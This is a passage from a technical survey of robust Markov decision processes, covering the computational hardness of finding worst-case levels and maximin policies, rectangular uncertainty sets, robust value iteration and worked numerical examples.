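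Choosing the lowest of many estimates also introduces a bias. Suppose a policy has a true return of 0.5 on each of 100 levels, each episode has a return of 0 or 1, and the adversary runs 25 episodes per level. The expected value of the lowest of the 100 averages is about 0.25, so the adversary will report a bad level where none exists because of bad luck in those 25 episodes. More generally, the expected value of the lowest estimate is never above the lowest true return and is usually below it. Running new episodes on the chosen level removes this bias from the estimate of its return, but another level may still have a lower true return.

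### Any search gives an upper bound

The worst-case return is a minimum over all levels, so for any level θ that a search finds,

min over θ′ in Θ of U_θ′(π) ≤ U_θ(π).

Every search gives an upper bound on the worst-case return. If 738 new episodes on the chosen level average 0.40, the worst-case return is at most 0.45 with at least 95% confidence. It could still be 0.1, on a level the search never tried.

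A weak adversary can miss a policy's worst levels and make the policy look better than it is, which makes policies hard to compare. If a search finds a lowest return of 0.4 for one policy and 0.3 for another, the first policy may be more robust, or the search may have missed the levels where it does worst.

Goh and colleagues describe the same problem in medical cost-effectiveness studies, where analysts often vary one or two uncertain probabilities at a time, or draw them at random. Neither approach covers all the combinations, so the analysts report a narrower range of outcomes than the true range.

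A lower bound on the worst-case return requires an argument that covers every level at once. One way to get such a bound is to give the adversary more freedom than it has. Goh and colleagues do this with an optimisation problem that treats the transitions out of each state as independent of those out of other states. If they are independent, the uncertainty set is rectangular and the answer is exact. Otherwise, the answer can't exceed the true worst-case return.

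In the four-vertex graph, this extra freedom lets the adversary send the agent from B to C and then back and forth between C and D forever. The agent collects only its initial reward, so the lower bound is 1, while the true worst-case return is 2.91. Although the bound is loose, combining it with a search that found the full cycle would prove that the worst-case return lies between 1 and 2.91.

### Where the theorems do not apply

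The reduction from Hamiltonian cycles uses sets of transition tables that few designers would build, so the sets of levels that designers do build may have enough structure for a fast search. The theorems also don't show how close a practical search typically gets to the worst level.

When there are only a few levels, the adversary can try them all. If the transition probabilities are known, finding a stationary policy's return on one level means solving a system of linear equations with one equation per state. Repeating this for 1,000 levels is routine. But when parameters define the levels, the number of levels grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten possible values per parameter, three parameters give 1,000 levels and twelve give a trillion.

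The shape of the uncertainty set matters too. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular L_p Robust Markov Decision Processes*, study balls, which are sets that contain every transition table within a given distance of a central estimate. They argue that the theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues does not cover these sets, because its proof translates a problem with many linear constraints into an uncertainty set with equally many, and a ball has only one constraint, on distance. The translation still works for one way of measuring distance, but it produces only problems with one simple constraint, which are easy to solve. This removes a reason to think that balls are hard, but it doesn't prove that they are easy, and Kumar and colleagues call them "potentially tractable".

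Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, attribute most of the difficulty of robust MDPs to finding the worst case. They show that the agent can efficiently compute the best stationary policy whenever dynamic programming can find the worst case. A short list of levels does not generally meet that condition. An adversary can easily check every level on the list, but choosing the best policy for it can still be NP-hard.

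## Why finding the best policy is hard even with few levels

With only two levels, the adversary can check both. The agent still has to find the policy that maximizes the lower of the two returns, and how hard that is depends heavily on what the policy may remember.

### An irrational optimum

One of Grand-Clément's examples can be pictured as a room with a red door and a blue door. On the red level, only the red door opens, and what lies behind it is worth 1 in total. On the blue level, only the blue door opens, and what lies behind it is worth 2. Trying a locked door takes one step and earns nothing. The discount factor is 1/2, so each wasted step halves the value of everything that follows.

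A stationary policy tries the red door with the same probability x at every step. On the red level its return U satisfies U = x + (1 − x)U/2, and on the blue level U = 2(1 − x) + xU/2. The solutions are

red level: 2x/(1 + x), blue level: 4(1 − x)/(2 − x).

The first rises with x and the second falls, so the lower of the two is highest where they are equal. Setting them equal gives x² + 2x − 2 = 0, so x = √3 − 1, or about 0.732. The worst-case return is about 0.845.

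Every number in the problem's description is a simple fraction, but the optimal probability is irrational. An ordinary MDP with rational inputs always has an optimal policy with rational entries, which linear programming can find. Grand-Clément compares this example to games with more than two players, where John Nash showed in 1951 that equilibria may be irrational. An algorithm that writes probabilities as fractions can only approximate an irrational policy, though the loss may be small. Rounding x to 0.73 lowers the guarantee by about 0.0014.

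An agent that can count steps does better on these two levels by trying the red door first and the blue door from then on. This earns 1 on both levels, and no policy can earn more than 1 on the red level. The irrational policy is optimal among all policies only on a larger set of levels, which Grand-Clément uses in the original example. In that set, the red door opens with probability p at each attempt and the blue door with probability 1 − p, for any p from 0 to 1. "Red first, then blue" earns only 0.828 there when p is about 0.59.

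### Returns that do not form a convex set

Grand-Clément also considers a version in which the blue door leads to something worth 4. Each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are its returns on the red and blue levels. As x goes from 0 to 1, the stationary policies trace a curve from (0, 4) to (1, 0), passing through (0.5, 3.2) at x = 1/3. An even mixture of "always red" and "always blue" earns (0.5, 2). No stationary policy has these returns, so the set of stationary policies' points is not convex.

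The returns of the history-dependent policies fill a quadrilateral with corners at (0, 4) for "always blue", (0.5, 4) for "blue first, then red", (1, 2) for "red first, then blue" and (1, 0) for "always red". Grand-Clément proves that the set of returns is convex for any finite list of levels if the agent may use its whole history, because the agent can then reproduce any mixture of policies.

If the set of returns that policies can achieve across the levels is convex, every local optimum of the worst-case return is also a global one. Suppose some policy has a higher worst-case return than the current one. Each point on the straight line between their returns is achieved by some policy, and the worst-case return is higher than the current one everywhere along that line. So even an arbitrarily small move along it is an improvement. If the set is not convex, the line may leave it, and there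 may be no small move that improves the worst case.

The best stationary policy can be easy to find even when the set is non-convex. In this example, the curve bulges towards high returns, so bisection quickly finds that policy, which guarantees about 0.93. The search becomes hard when the set has a dent on that side.

### A policy that no small change improves

Li (2025) constructs such a case with two levels and two decisions in *Computational Hardness of Static Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*. Li uses costs, which become returns when the signs are reversed. The agent presses a red or blue button, enters one of two rooms and presses a button again. The return depends only on the two presses.

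| First press | Second press red | Second press blue |
|---|---|---|
| Red | −1 | 0 |
| Blue | 1 | −1 |

On one level, the red button leads to the first room and the blue button to the second. On the other level, the red button leads to the second room and the blue button to the first. Li studies Markovian policies, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state and the time step. Such a policy cannot tell from the room which button the agent pressed first.

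"Red, then blue" earns 0 on both levels, and "blue, then red" earns 1 on both. To move gradually from the first policy to the second, the agent has to raise q, the probability of pressing blue first. Even with the best possible second press, its worst-case return falls as −q, reaching −1/3 at q = 1/3, and then rises as 2q − 1. Li proves that every sufficiently small change to "red, then blue" lowers the worst-case return, so a gradient method that reaches this policy stays there.

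With one known level, no randomised Markovian policy is a trap of this kind. The agent could first learn to press red in the room it never enters, without lowering its reward, and then change its first press. With two levels, the agent enters that room on the other level, so learning to press red there lowers its reward. An agent that remembered its first press would also escape the trap, because it could learn the rule "after blue, press red" before it started pressing blue first.

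Ties between levels also make the best policy hard to find. Li shows that if the list of levels is finite and every policy has a unique worst level, then the same level is worst for all policies, and the problem is an ordinary MDP. So if the worst level depends on the policy, some policies have two levels tied for worst. At those policies, the worst-case return usually has a kink, and the gradients for the two levels may point in different directions.

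### Dividing weights into equal halves

Local optima make particular algorithms fail, but Li shows that no algorithm can find the best policy quickly in every case unless P equals NP. The proof is a reduction from set partition, the problem of dividing a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal sums.

Each number w becomes a junction where the agent turns left or right. Only left turns are penalized on the first level and only right turns on the second, with a penalty of w in each case. A deterministic Markovian policy's total penalty is therefore the sum of the weights where it turns left on the first level, and the sum of the remaining weights on the second. With the weights 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4, turning left at the first two junctions and right at the rest gives a total penalty of 15 on both levels. The lowest achievable worst-case penalty is half the total weight exactly when the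 numbers can be divided into two groups with equal sums, so finding the best deterministic Markovian policy is NP-hard.

A randomised policy has an easy answer here, since tossing a coin at every junction has an expected cost of half the total on either level. Li therefore adds a second junction to each stage. On the first level, a left turn at the first junction costs w and leads to the second junction, where another left turn costs 1. On the second level, right turns have these effects. All other turns are free. Let a and b be the probabilities of turning left at the two junctions of a stage. The costs on the two levels then add up to

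Σ w + Σ [ ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) ],

where both sums run over the stages. The terms in brackets are never negative, so the higher of the two costs is at least half the total weight. To reach that bound, every bracket must be zero, which forces either a = 1 and b = 0 or a = 0 and b = 1. The agent can't randomise, and it is back to dividing the weights equally. Finding the best randomised Markovian policy for two levels is therefore NP-hard too.

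These reductions need weights with many digits. When the weights are small, a program can solve set partition quickly by tabulating the possible subset sums, so the proofs do not establish strong NP-hardness. They also do not cover agents with memory. In both constructions, the outcome of the first junction reveals the level, and an agent that remembers this outcome can avoid all later costs.

### The size of a history

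Li leaves out history-dependent policies because the space needed to store one can grow exponentially with episode length. With two actions and three observations, each step adds one of six action–observation pairs to the history. After 20 steps there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible histories. A table that stored one bit for each, to choose between the two actions, would take up about 457 terabytes.

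Grand-Clément shows that in an infinite episode, a policy can stop using its history after some number of steps with little loss. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the discounted rewards after the first 66 steps total less than 0.01. But with six pairs per step, there are still about 2 × 10⁵¹ possible histories of that length.

The agent rarely needs a separate entry for each history. In the earlier two-door game, it only has to remember the outcome of its first visit. There are too many histories to list an action for each one, but a shorter summary of the past may be enough.

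### The level as a hidden state

Suppose that the adversary has committed to a distribution over levels. The agent then faces a single POMDP whose state has two parts: the ordinary state, which changes, and the level, which is hidden and never changes. If the agent observes the ordinary state, all it needs to keep from its history is its belief b, the probability of each level given what has happened. After action a takes the agent from state s to s′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief

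b′(θ) = b(θ) P_θ(s, a, s′) / Σ b(θ′) P_θ′(s, a, s′),

where P_θ contains the transition probabilities of level θ and the sum runs over all levels θ′. For example, suppose that the left door leads to the good room with probability 0.8 on the left level and 0.2 on the right level. An agent that starts with even odds and twice finds the good room behind the left door raises its belief in the left level from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 0.94.

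The maximin problem does not specify a distribution over levels, but when the minimax theorem applies, a planner can compute the maximin value by searching for the worst distribution and solving one POMDP for each candidate. With two levels, the search is over a single probability.

Approximate planning with memory is much harder with many levels than with two because there are many more beliefs to plan over. With two levels and an observed state, a planner can round the belief to multiples of 0.01, which leaves 101 values, and run dynamic programming over the rounded belief, the state and the time step. The error shrinks as the grid becomes finer. With ten levels, the same spacing gives about 4.3 trillion beliefs.

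Grand-Clément reports that exactly maximising even the plain average of the returns on two levels is NP-hard for history-dependent policies, and so is maximising the lower of the two returns. Grand-Clément's notes cite other work for the proofs. For the second claim, they cite Li, whose 2025 theorems cover only Markovian policies, so the evidence for that claim is weaker.

### Complexity classes for lists of levels

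Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, classify the complexity of the maximin problem for finite lists of environments that share their states, actions and observations. They call such a list a multi-environment POMDP, or a multi-environment MDP if the agent observes the state. The problem is to decide whether some policy has an expected total reward, over a fixed number of steps, of at least B in every environment.

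For a single MDP, this question is in P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. For a multi-environment MDP and history-dependent policies, it is PSPACE-complete, a result that Bovy and colleagues credit to earlier work. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other problem in this class, which includes all of NP.

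The complexity rises from P to PSPACE because the level is hidden. If chance selects one of several MDPs, the agent no longer faces an MDP, because it cannot observe which one it is in. Some other kinds of environment, such as blind MDPs, do not have this problem. In a blind MDP the agent never observes anything useful, and a random choice among blind MDPs is a larger blind MDP. Bovy and colleagues use this property to show that the question is NP-complete for one blind MDP and remains so for a list of them.

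The same holds for POMDPs with deterministic transitions and observations. In the mazes of Dennis and colleagues, turning and moving forward have deterministic effects, and the agent's observations, which come from a small window, are also deterministic. A finite list of such mazes with a fixed time limit therefore belongs to a class for which the problem is NP-complete, which is probably easier than PSPACE-complete.

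Bovy and colleagues prove that the maximin problem for multi-environment MDPs is ∃ℝ-complete when policies are randomised and Markovian. The class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that amount to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It lies between NP and PSPACE. The maximin problem can be written in this form, with the action probabilities and the value of each state at each time step on each level as unknowns. Each value is an average over actions, weighted by the action probabilities, so the equations contain products of unknowns. Irrational optima suggest why NP may be too small a class, since an optimal policy may have no finite description in fractions that a computer could check.

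Other theorems concern sets of levels that are too large to list. In *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012), the adversary may change the rewards and transitions in at most D states. The paper shows that the maximin problem is NP-hard even if the options in each state form a line segment between two points. The proof is a reduction from vertex cover, the problem of finding a small set of vertices that touches every edge of a graph. The result holds for both history-dependent and Markovian policies.

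The table lists the results by type of environment and policy. In every row except the one marked "average", the objective is the worst-case return or cost.

| Environments | Policies | Number of levels | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPs, fixed horizon | Markovian, deterministic | 2 | NP-hard | Li |
| MDPs, fixed horizon | Markovian, randomised | 2 | NP-hard | Li |
| MDPs, fixed horizon | Markovian, randomised | Any finite list | ∃ℝ-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
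| MDPs, fixed horizon | History-dependent | Any finite list | PSPACE-complete | Bovy and colleagues, from earlier work |
| POMDPs, fixed horizon | History-dependent | Any finite list | PSPACE-complete | Bovy and colleagues, from earlier work |
| Deterministic POMDPs, fixed horizon | History-dependent | Any finite list | NP-complete | Bovy and colleagues |
| MDPs, discounted or fixed horizon (average) | History-dependent | 2 | NP-hard | Grand-Clément, from earlier work |
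| MDPs, discounted | History-dependent | 2 | NP-hard | Grand-Clément, stated without proof |
| MDPs with changes in at most D states | History-dependent or Markovian | Infinitely many | NP-hard | *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* |

In the rows marked "any finite list", the length of the list is part of the input. Proving that the problem is hard for such lists does not prove that it is hard with only two levels, so Li treats that case separately.

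Bovy and colleagues note that, for discounted POMDPs with an infinite horizon, whether some policy reaches a given return is undecidable even with a single environment. This means no algorithm can answer the question correctly in every case. Approximation is still possible because discounting makes rewards in the distant future negligible.

### Neural policies

A neural network computes action probabilities from its weights instead of storing them in a table, and training changes the weights in small steps. The network's return is generally neither concave in its weights nor convex in the adversary's parameters. If it were both, neither side could get stuck in a local optimum against a fixed opponent. The minimax theorem would also apply, provided the sets of weights and parameters were convex and compact.

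The problem can arise even in a one-step game. Suppose that the agent's network outputs a position x between 0 and 1, the adversary places a hazard at a position θ in the same range, and the return is (x − θ)². If the agent commits first, the adversary puts the hazard at the same position and the return is 0. If the adversary commits first, its best choice is the middle, and the agent earns 1/4 by going to either end. No pair of positions is an equilibrium, because the agent can gain by moving away if the positions are the same, and the adversary can gain by moving the hazard onto the agent if they differ.

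The return in this game is convex in x, but the minimax theorem requires it to be concave for the maximising player. Randomising removes the problem. An agent that goes to each end with probability 1/2 has an expected return of θ²/2 + (1 − θ)²/2, which is at least 1/4 wherever the hazard is. A network with a single deterministic output cannot represent this policy.

Training can still get stuck when the network outputs probabilities. In Li's two-button game, a small change in the weights of a network without memory changes its action probabilities only slightly. If the network has learned "red, then blue", no small change in its weights can raise its worst-case return. Li notes that gradient methods have global guarantees for single MDPs, and that similar arguments work for some two-player games and some robust MDPs. The example shows that these guarantees do not extend to arbitrary level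 sets, even with only two levels and two decisions.

### The claim that exact maximin is intractable

Sygkounas and colleagues write that solving the maximin problem exactly "is computationally intractable", but they give neither a proof nor a reference. They also don't specify which policies and levels they mean, and whether the problem is intractable depends on both.

For large level sets with linked transitions, the hardness of finding the best policy follows from the hardness of finding the worst level. In an MDP with one action, the only policy is the best one, so computing the maximin value means computing that policy's worst-case return. Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, credit Wiesemann and colleagues with showing that finding the best policy is also NP-hard for general convex uncertainty sets.

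Li's result shows that finding the best policy for a short list of levels is hard if the policy has no memory. If the policy has memory, the PSPACE-completeness result shows this only when the list may grow. Both results concern exact answers, and they rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P differs from NP or, for the PSPACE result, from PSPACE.

The hidden-level results don't apply to some of the experiments by Sygkounas and colleagues, because the agent's observation reveals the level at the start. In their maze environment the agent observes the entire grid, including walls, keys and doors, and in their two-dimensional navigation task it receives the position and size of every obstacle. A single policy can therefore choose the best behaviour for each level separately, and a policy that is optimal on every level is also maximin.

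In a plain maze without keys, a program that computes the shortest route through the grid it observes is an optimal policy, and it runs in polynomial time. Locked doors make planning harder because each one can double the number of configurations to consider, so ten doors can multiply it by 1,024. The agent can act optimally without knowing the maximin value, which would require finding the maze where the best achievable return is lowest.

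Their third environment, a driving simulator, is only partially observable, so the agent may have to infer important features of the level while it drives, as in the problems that Bovy and colleagues classify. But those hardness results apply to levels given as a list of transition tables. They do not carry over directly to the simulator, because its levels are programs that a language model writes.

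## Special cases that can be solved exactly

Finding the worst level is hard because the adversary's choices in different states are linked. If the adversary can set the transitions out of each state independently, dynamic programming works for the adversary as well as for the agent. Uncertainty sets with this property are called rectangular because a rectangle likewise contains every combination of its allowed horizontal and vertical positions.

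### Two kinds of rectangular set

Let 𝒫_s be the set of transition matrices that the adversary may choose in state s, where each matrix has one row of probabilities for each action. An uncertainty set is s-rectangular if it contains every combination of one choice from each 𝒫_s. It is (s,a)-rectangular if the adversary can also choose each action's row independently. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is s-rectangular, but the converse is false.

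Grand-Clément tests whether a set is s-rectangular by combining the transitions of some states from one member with those of the remaining states from another. The set passes if the result is still in the set for any two members, however the states are divided between them.

The earlier two-door game passes this test because only the starting room has uncertain transitions. It is not (s,a)-rectangular, because if the good room is behind the left door, the bad room must be behind the right one. An adversary that could choose the room behind each door separately would put the bad room behind both, and every policy would earn 0.

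In applications, researchers often start with estimated transition probabilities and let the adversary change them by a limited amount in each state, or for each state and action. Suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the values of these states are 10, 6 and 0. If the absolute changes in the probabilities can total at most 0.2, the adversary should move 0.1 of probability from the best state to the worst. This lowers the expected value from 8.2 to 7.2. The adversary solves a small problem like this for each state and action.

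### The adversary's own decision process

For a fixed stationary policy π and an s-rectangular set, Grand-Clément treats the search for the worst level as an ordinary MDP in which the adversary chooses the actions. The states stay the same, the adversary's actions in state s are the members of 𝒫_s, and its reward is the negative of the agent's expected reward. A deterministic stationary policy for the adversary picks one member of 𝒫_s in each state s. Because the set is s-rectangular, every combination of these picks is a permitted level.

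The agent's worst-case value v(s) from each state then satisfies

v(s) = min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σ_a π(s, a) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

This requires 𝒫 to be compact, but 𝒫 need not be convex. The same level is worst from every starting state, which is not generally true of other uncertainty sets.

### Robust value iteration

To find the best policy as well, the agent maximises over its action probabilities in each state. The robust Bellman operator T takes a list v of estimated values, one per state, and returns a new list:

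(Tv)(s) = max over π(s) of min over P_s in 𝒫_s of Σ_a π(s, a) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

Robust value iteration starts from any list and applies T repeatedly. The earlier room with a red door and a blue door is a small example. The red door opens with probability p at each attempt and leads to something worth 1, the blue door opens with probability 1 − p and leads to something worth 2, and the discount factor is 1/2. The adversary may choose any p from 0 to 1. If v is the current estimate of the room's value and x is the probability of trying the red door, the next estimate is

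max over x of min{ x + (1 − x)v/2, 2(1 − x) + xv/2 }.

The two terms correspond to p = 1 and p = 0. Intermediate values of p give weighted averages of the two, so the adversary does not need them here. Starting from v = 0, the updates are:

| Update | Probability of trying red | New value of the room |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 2 | 0.714 | 0.810 |
| 3 | 0.728 | 0.838 |
| 4 | 0.731 | 0.844 |
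| 5 | 0.732 | 0.845 |

The probability converges to √3 − 1, the irrational optimum from the earlier example. Value iteration never reaches this limit exactly, but it comes within 0.0003 of it after five updates.

The updates converge because T is a contraction. If two lists v and w differ by at most δ in every state, the expression inside the maximum and minimum differs by at most γδ, because the probabilities sum to 1 and γ multiplies the values. Taking the minimum and then the maximum cannot increase this difference, so Tv and Tw differ by at most γδ. T therefore has exactly one fixed point v\*, and each update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ. Reducing the error a thousandfold takes at most 66 updates at γ = 0.9, and at most 1,379 at the γ = 0.995 that Dennis and colleagues used in their mazes. The updates can stop once one of them changes no value by more than ε(1 −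 γ), because all the values are then within ε of v\*.

Li and colleagues quote a bound for s-rectangular uncertainty sets defined by finitely many linear and convex quadratic constraints. The time to find a policy within ε of the best is polynomial in the size of the problem and grows only as log²(1/ε).

Policy iteration also works, alternating between computing the current policy's worst-case values and improving the policy, but each round requires solving the adversary's whole MDP. The usual linear programme for MDPs does not extend to this problem, because T combines a maximum with a minimum and is in general neither convex nor concave. For (s,a)-rectangular sets with linear constraints, Grand-Clément derives a linear programme that has a block of variables for every deterministic stationary policy. With two actions per state, each additional state doubles the programme's size, so it is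 of little practical use.

### When convexity matters

Let π\* be a stationary policy that achieves the maximum in Tv\* in every state. Its worst-case values are v\*, because the adversary's choices in the separate states together form a permitted level. Any other stationary policy π has worst-case values v^π that satisfy v^π ≤ Tv^π, because T maximises over policies. Applying T repeatedly preserves the inequality, and the right-hand side converges to v\*. So no stationary policy has a higher worst-case value than π\* from any state.

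A history-dependent policy can still do better if the set is not convex. In the two-door game with only the levels p = 0 and p = 1, robust value iteration returns 2.37, the guarantee for stationary policies, but an agent with memory can guarantee 4.29. Adding all the weighted averages of the adversary's options does not change T, because the adversary minimises a linear function in each state. However, adding them can lower the guarantee of an agent with memory, as it did in the two-door game.

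If 𝒫 is convex, compact and s-rectangular, v\* gives the maximin value among all policies. The expression inside T is linear in the agent's probabilities and linear in the adversary's, so the maximum and minimum can be swapped in each state. This yields a level P\* on which π\* is optimal. Memory doesn't help in an ordinary MDP with known transitions such as P\*, so no history-dependent policy can earn more there than π\*. In the room with the red and blue doors, P\* is the level p = √3 − 1, where both doors are equally good and no policy earns more than 0.845.

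### When a deterministic policy is enough

In an (s,a)-rectangular set, the adversary can choose the worst row for each action without considering how often the agent takes it. The operator simplifies to

(Tv)(s) = max over a of min over P_sa in 𝒫_sa of Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ].

The agent compares one number per action and picks the action with the largest, so some optimal policy is deterministic and stationary. Convexity is not needed here because the adversary gains nothing from moving after the agent.

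With an s-rectangular set, the agent may have to randomise. Grand-Clément shows that in each state s it needs to mix at most d + 1 actions, where d is the dimension of 𝒫_s, the set of possible transitions out of s. If those transitions depend linearly on a single uncertain number, two actions are enough, however many are available.

### Uncertain rewards

If the adversary controls only the rewards, the problem is easy without rectangularity. Let μ(s, a) be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The return is then

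R(π, r) = Σ μ(s, a) P(s, a, s′) r(s, a, s′),

where the sum runs over all s, a and s′. For fixed transitions, this is linear in r and linear in μ. The frequencies μ that policies can produce are exactly the non-negative solutions of

Σ_a μ(s′, a) = p₀(s′) + γ Σ μ(s, a) P(s, a, s′) for every state s′,

where p₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the sum on the right runs over all s and a. With a finite list of reward functions r₁, …, r_K, the agent maximises a number t subject to these equations and the K constraints

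t ≤ Σ μ(s, a) P(s, a, s′) r_i(s, a, s′).

This is a linear programme, and dividing μ(s, a) by the total for state s gives the policy's action probabilities.

A polytope of rewards needs no further theory, because a linear function reaches its minimum over a polytope at a corner. However, listing the corners can be impractical. If 100 rewards can each vary within their own interval, there are 2¹⁰⁰ corners. Linear programming duality avoids the list by replacing the adversary's minimisation with extra variables, whose number grows with the number of constraints that define the polytope.

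The policy may have to randomise. Grand-Clément gives an example with one state and two actions, where one action has a reward of 1 at every step, the other has a reward of 0, and the adversary chooses which is which. Tossing a coin at every step has an expected return of 0.5/(1 − γ), or 5 at a discount factor of 0.9, and no policy can guarantee more if the agent sees only states and actions. An agent that also sees its rewards can toss a coin once and then keep to the rewarded action, which has an expected return of 9.5. If the set of reward functions is convex, seeing the rewards no longer helps, because the adversary can give both actions a reward of 0.5.

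The problem becomes harder if the adversary controls rewards and transitions together and the rewards depend on the next state, because the expected reward is then a product of two quantities that the adversary controls. Suppose that one option sets a transition's probability and reward to 0, and another sets both to 1. Halfway between them, both are 1/2, so the expected reward is 1/4 rather than 1/2, the average of the two options' expected rewards. Grand-Clément proves that computing a fixed policy's worst-case return is NP-hard in this setting, even if the permitted pairs of rewards and transitions form a convex s-rectangular polytope. If the rewards don't depend on the next state, robust value iteration works again for convex, compact, s-rectangular sets.

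### One parameter in many states

Few level sets are rectangular. If a simulator has a single friction coefficient, changing it alters the transitions in every state where the agent moves, so the simulator cannot combine a slippery floor in the west of a room with a rough floor in the east. Sets of mazes are not rectangular either, because mixing the transitions of two mazes can produce a tile that the agent can enter from the north but not from the south. Short lists of levels are usually not rectangular, because a rectangular set with two options in each of 20 states has more than a million members.

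One can always enlarge a level set to the smallest rectangular set that contains it. A guarantee for the enlarged set also holds for the original, but it may be too pessimistic.

An example by Grand-Clément shows how much this can cost. An agent starts in one of two rooms with equal probability and makes one choice, between a first and a second action. A single parameter p between 0 and 1 affects both rooms. The expected rewards are:

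| Room and action | Expected reward | At p = 0 | At p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room A, first action | 1 − p | 1 | 0 |
| Room A, second action | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Room B, first action | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Room B, second action | 2p − 1 | −1 | 1 |

In room A, the agent should always take the first action. Suppose it takes the first action in room B with probability y. Its return, averaged over the two rooms, is y/2 at p = 0 and (1 − y)/2 at p = 1. The return is linear in p, so one of these is the worst case. The agent maximizes the lower of the two by setting y = 1/2, where both equal 0.25. The coin toss in room B is a hedge, because when p is high, room A gives a low return but the second action in room B gives a high one.

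If the adversary can set p separately in each room, it chooses p = 1 in room A and p = 0 in room B. The agent can then earn at most 0 in room A. In room B the second action loses 1, so the agent takes the first action and earns 0. The rectangular relaxation therefore has a maximin value of 0, compared with 0.25 for the original set. The relaxed problem's optimal policy is also worse on the original set, where it guarantees only 0 because it earns nothing at p = 1.

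The best policy for the shared parameter also depends on where the agent starts. An agent that always starts in room B has no need to hedge and should always take the first action. By contrast, when the uncertainty set is convex, compact and s-rectangular, one stationary policy is optimal for every distribution of starting states.

Relaxation also removes the benefit of learning. If the whole floor has the same unknown friction, an agent can slip a few times and adjust. In a convex rectangular relaxation, some stationary policy is optimal, so what the agent learns on one tile doesn't help it on the next. The maximin value is then the same whether the adversary fixes the transitions for the episode or chooses them again at each step.

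According to Li and colleagues, policies from the rectangular relaxation can be so cautious that they perform poorly in tests on new data. However, there is no general way to keep dynamic programming without the relaxation. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that dynamic programming gives the right worst-case returns for every reward function only on s-rectangular and (s,a)-rectangular sets, though other sets can work for particular reward functions. More precisely, the set's convex hull, which contains all weighted averages of its members, must be rectangular. For example, adding the centre of a square to its four corners breaks the set's rectangularity but leaves the hull unchanged, and the adversary gains nothing from the extra point.

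### Sets built from shared factors

The r-rectangular set is one attempt to link states without losing tractability. Each row of transition probabilities is a weighted average, with known weights, of r distributions over next states, called factors. The adversary chooses each factor independently. Several states can share a factor, which links the adversary's choices in those states, so the set is generally not rectangular.

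Goh and colleagues showed how to efficiently compute a policy's worst-case return on such sets, and Goyal and Grand-Clément extended the approach to finding optimal policies. Both results assume that the rewards do not depend on the next state. In 2026, Grand-Clément showed that computing the worst-case return is NP-hard without this assumption, even with a single factor.

The proof is a reduction from the clique problem, the problem of deciding whether a graph contains k vertices that are all joined to one another. The states are the vertices and a separate starting state. At every step the agent moves to a vertex drawn from the same distribution p, which the adversary chooses. The reward for a move between vertices is 0 if the graph joins the old vertex to the new one, and 1 otherwise, including when the agent stays where it is. If the largest clique has three vertices, the adversary should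 spread p evenly over them, so that the agent gets a reward only when it stays put, a third of the time. By a theorem of Motzkin and Straus, the lowest expected reward for a move between vertices is 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest clique. The first move gives no reward, and at a discount factor of 1/2 the weights of all later moves sum to 1, so the worst-case return is also 1/ω. This is at most 1/k exactly when the graph has a clique of size k.

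Grand-Clément credits OpenAI's ChatGPT with finding this proof and the one for joint uncertainty in rewards and transitions. Both proofs are recent and appear in lecture notes, but they are short enough to check by hand. The earlier theorems still hold, but these proofs show that they need their assumption about rewards. That assumption fails in the mazes of Dennis and colleagues if the agent receives the reward when it moves onto the goal tile.

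When the assumption holds, an r-rectangular problem can be converted into an (s,a)-rectangular one by treating each portal as an extra state. The discount factor becomes √γ because each original step now takes two. Grand-Clément and colleagues prove more generally that if dynamic programming works on a non-rectangular set under this assumption, some rectangular set gives the same results. They conclude that these non-rectangular sets do not offer a different assessment of a policy.

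### A budget of changes

Another solvable case limits how often the adversary may act. In a variant of the model from *Lightning Does Not Strike Twice*, the adversary can depart from a known transition table at most k times per episode, and the agent observes each departure. Grand-Clément adds the number of departures so far to the state. This creates k + 1 copies of the original states and turns the problem into a turn-based game with full information. Such games are closely related to (s,a)-rectangular robust MDPs.

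The agent must know how much of the budget the adversary has used. This is a strong requirement, because an agent that observes only the next state often cannot tell whether an unlikely move came from a changed transition or from chance.

### Algorithms for other sets

Without rectangularity, algorithms have to give up speed, accuracy or generality. Li and colleagues treat the level as a point ξ in a convex, compact set of parameters and follow the gradient of the policy's expected cost with respect to ξ. The gradient is a sum over all transitions. Each term is the product of how often the agent takes an action in a state, the cost that follows the transition and the effect of ξ on the transition's probability. The gradient for a friction coefficient, for example, therefore combines its effects throughout the environment.

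Li and colleagues' complete method is an actor–critic algorithm. The critic searches for a level that is nearly the worst for the current policy, and the actor then changes the policy to do better on that level. The algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best stationary one in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε⁴, so halving the permitted error multiplies the iterations by 16. This count doesn't include the critic's work within each iteration, where finding the worst level is NP-hard. The table compares this algorithm with other methods that they propose or review.

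| Method | Result | Cost or limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Robust value iteration on the rectangular relaxation | A safe guarantee | Can be too pessimistic |
| Approximate policy iteration by Wiesemann and colleagues | An approximate solution in polynomial time | Accurate only for small uncertainty sets |
| Frank–Wolfe gradient method | A level where the gradient method stops, for a fixed policy | May not be the worst level |
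| Earlier projected gradient method | The best stationary policy | Needs a separate method for finding worst levels, and assumes that each policy has finitely many |
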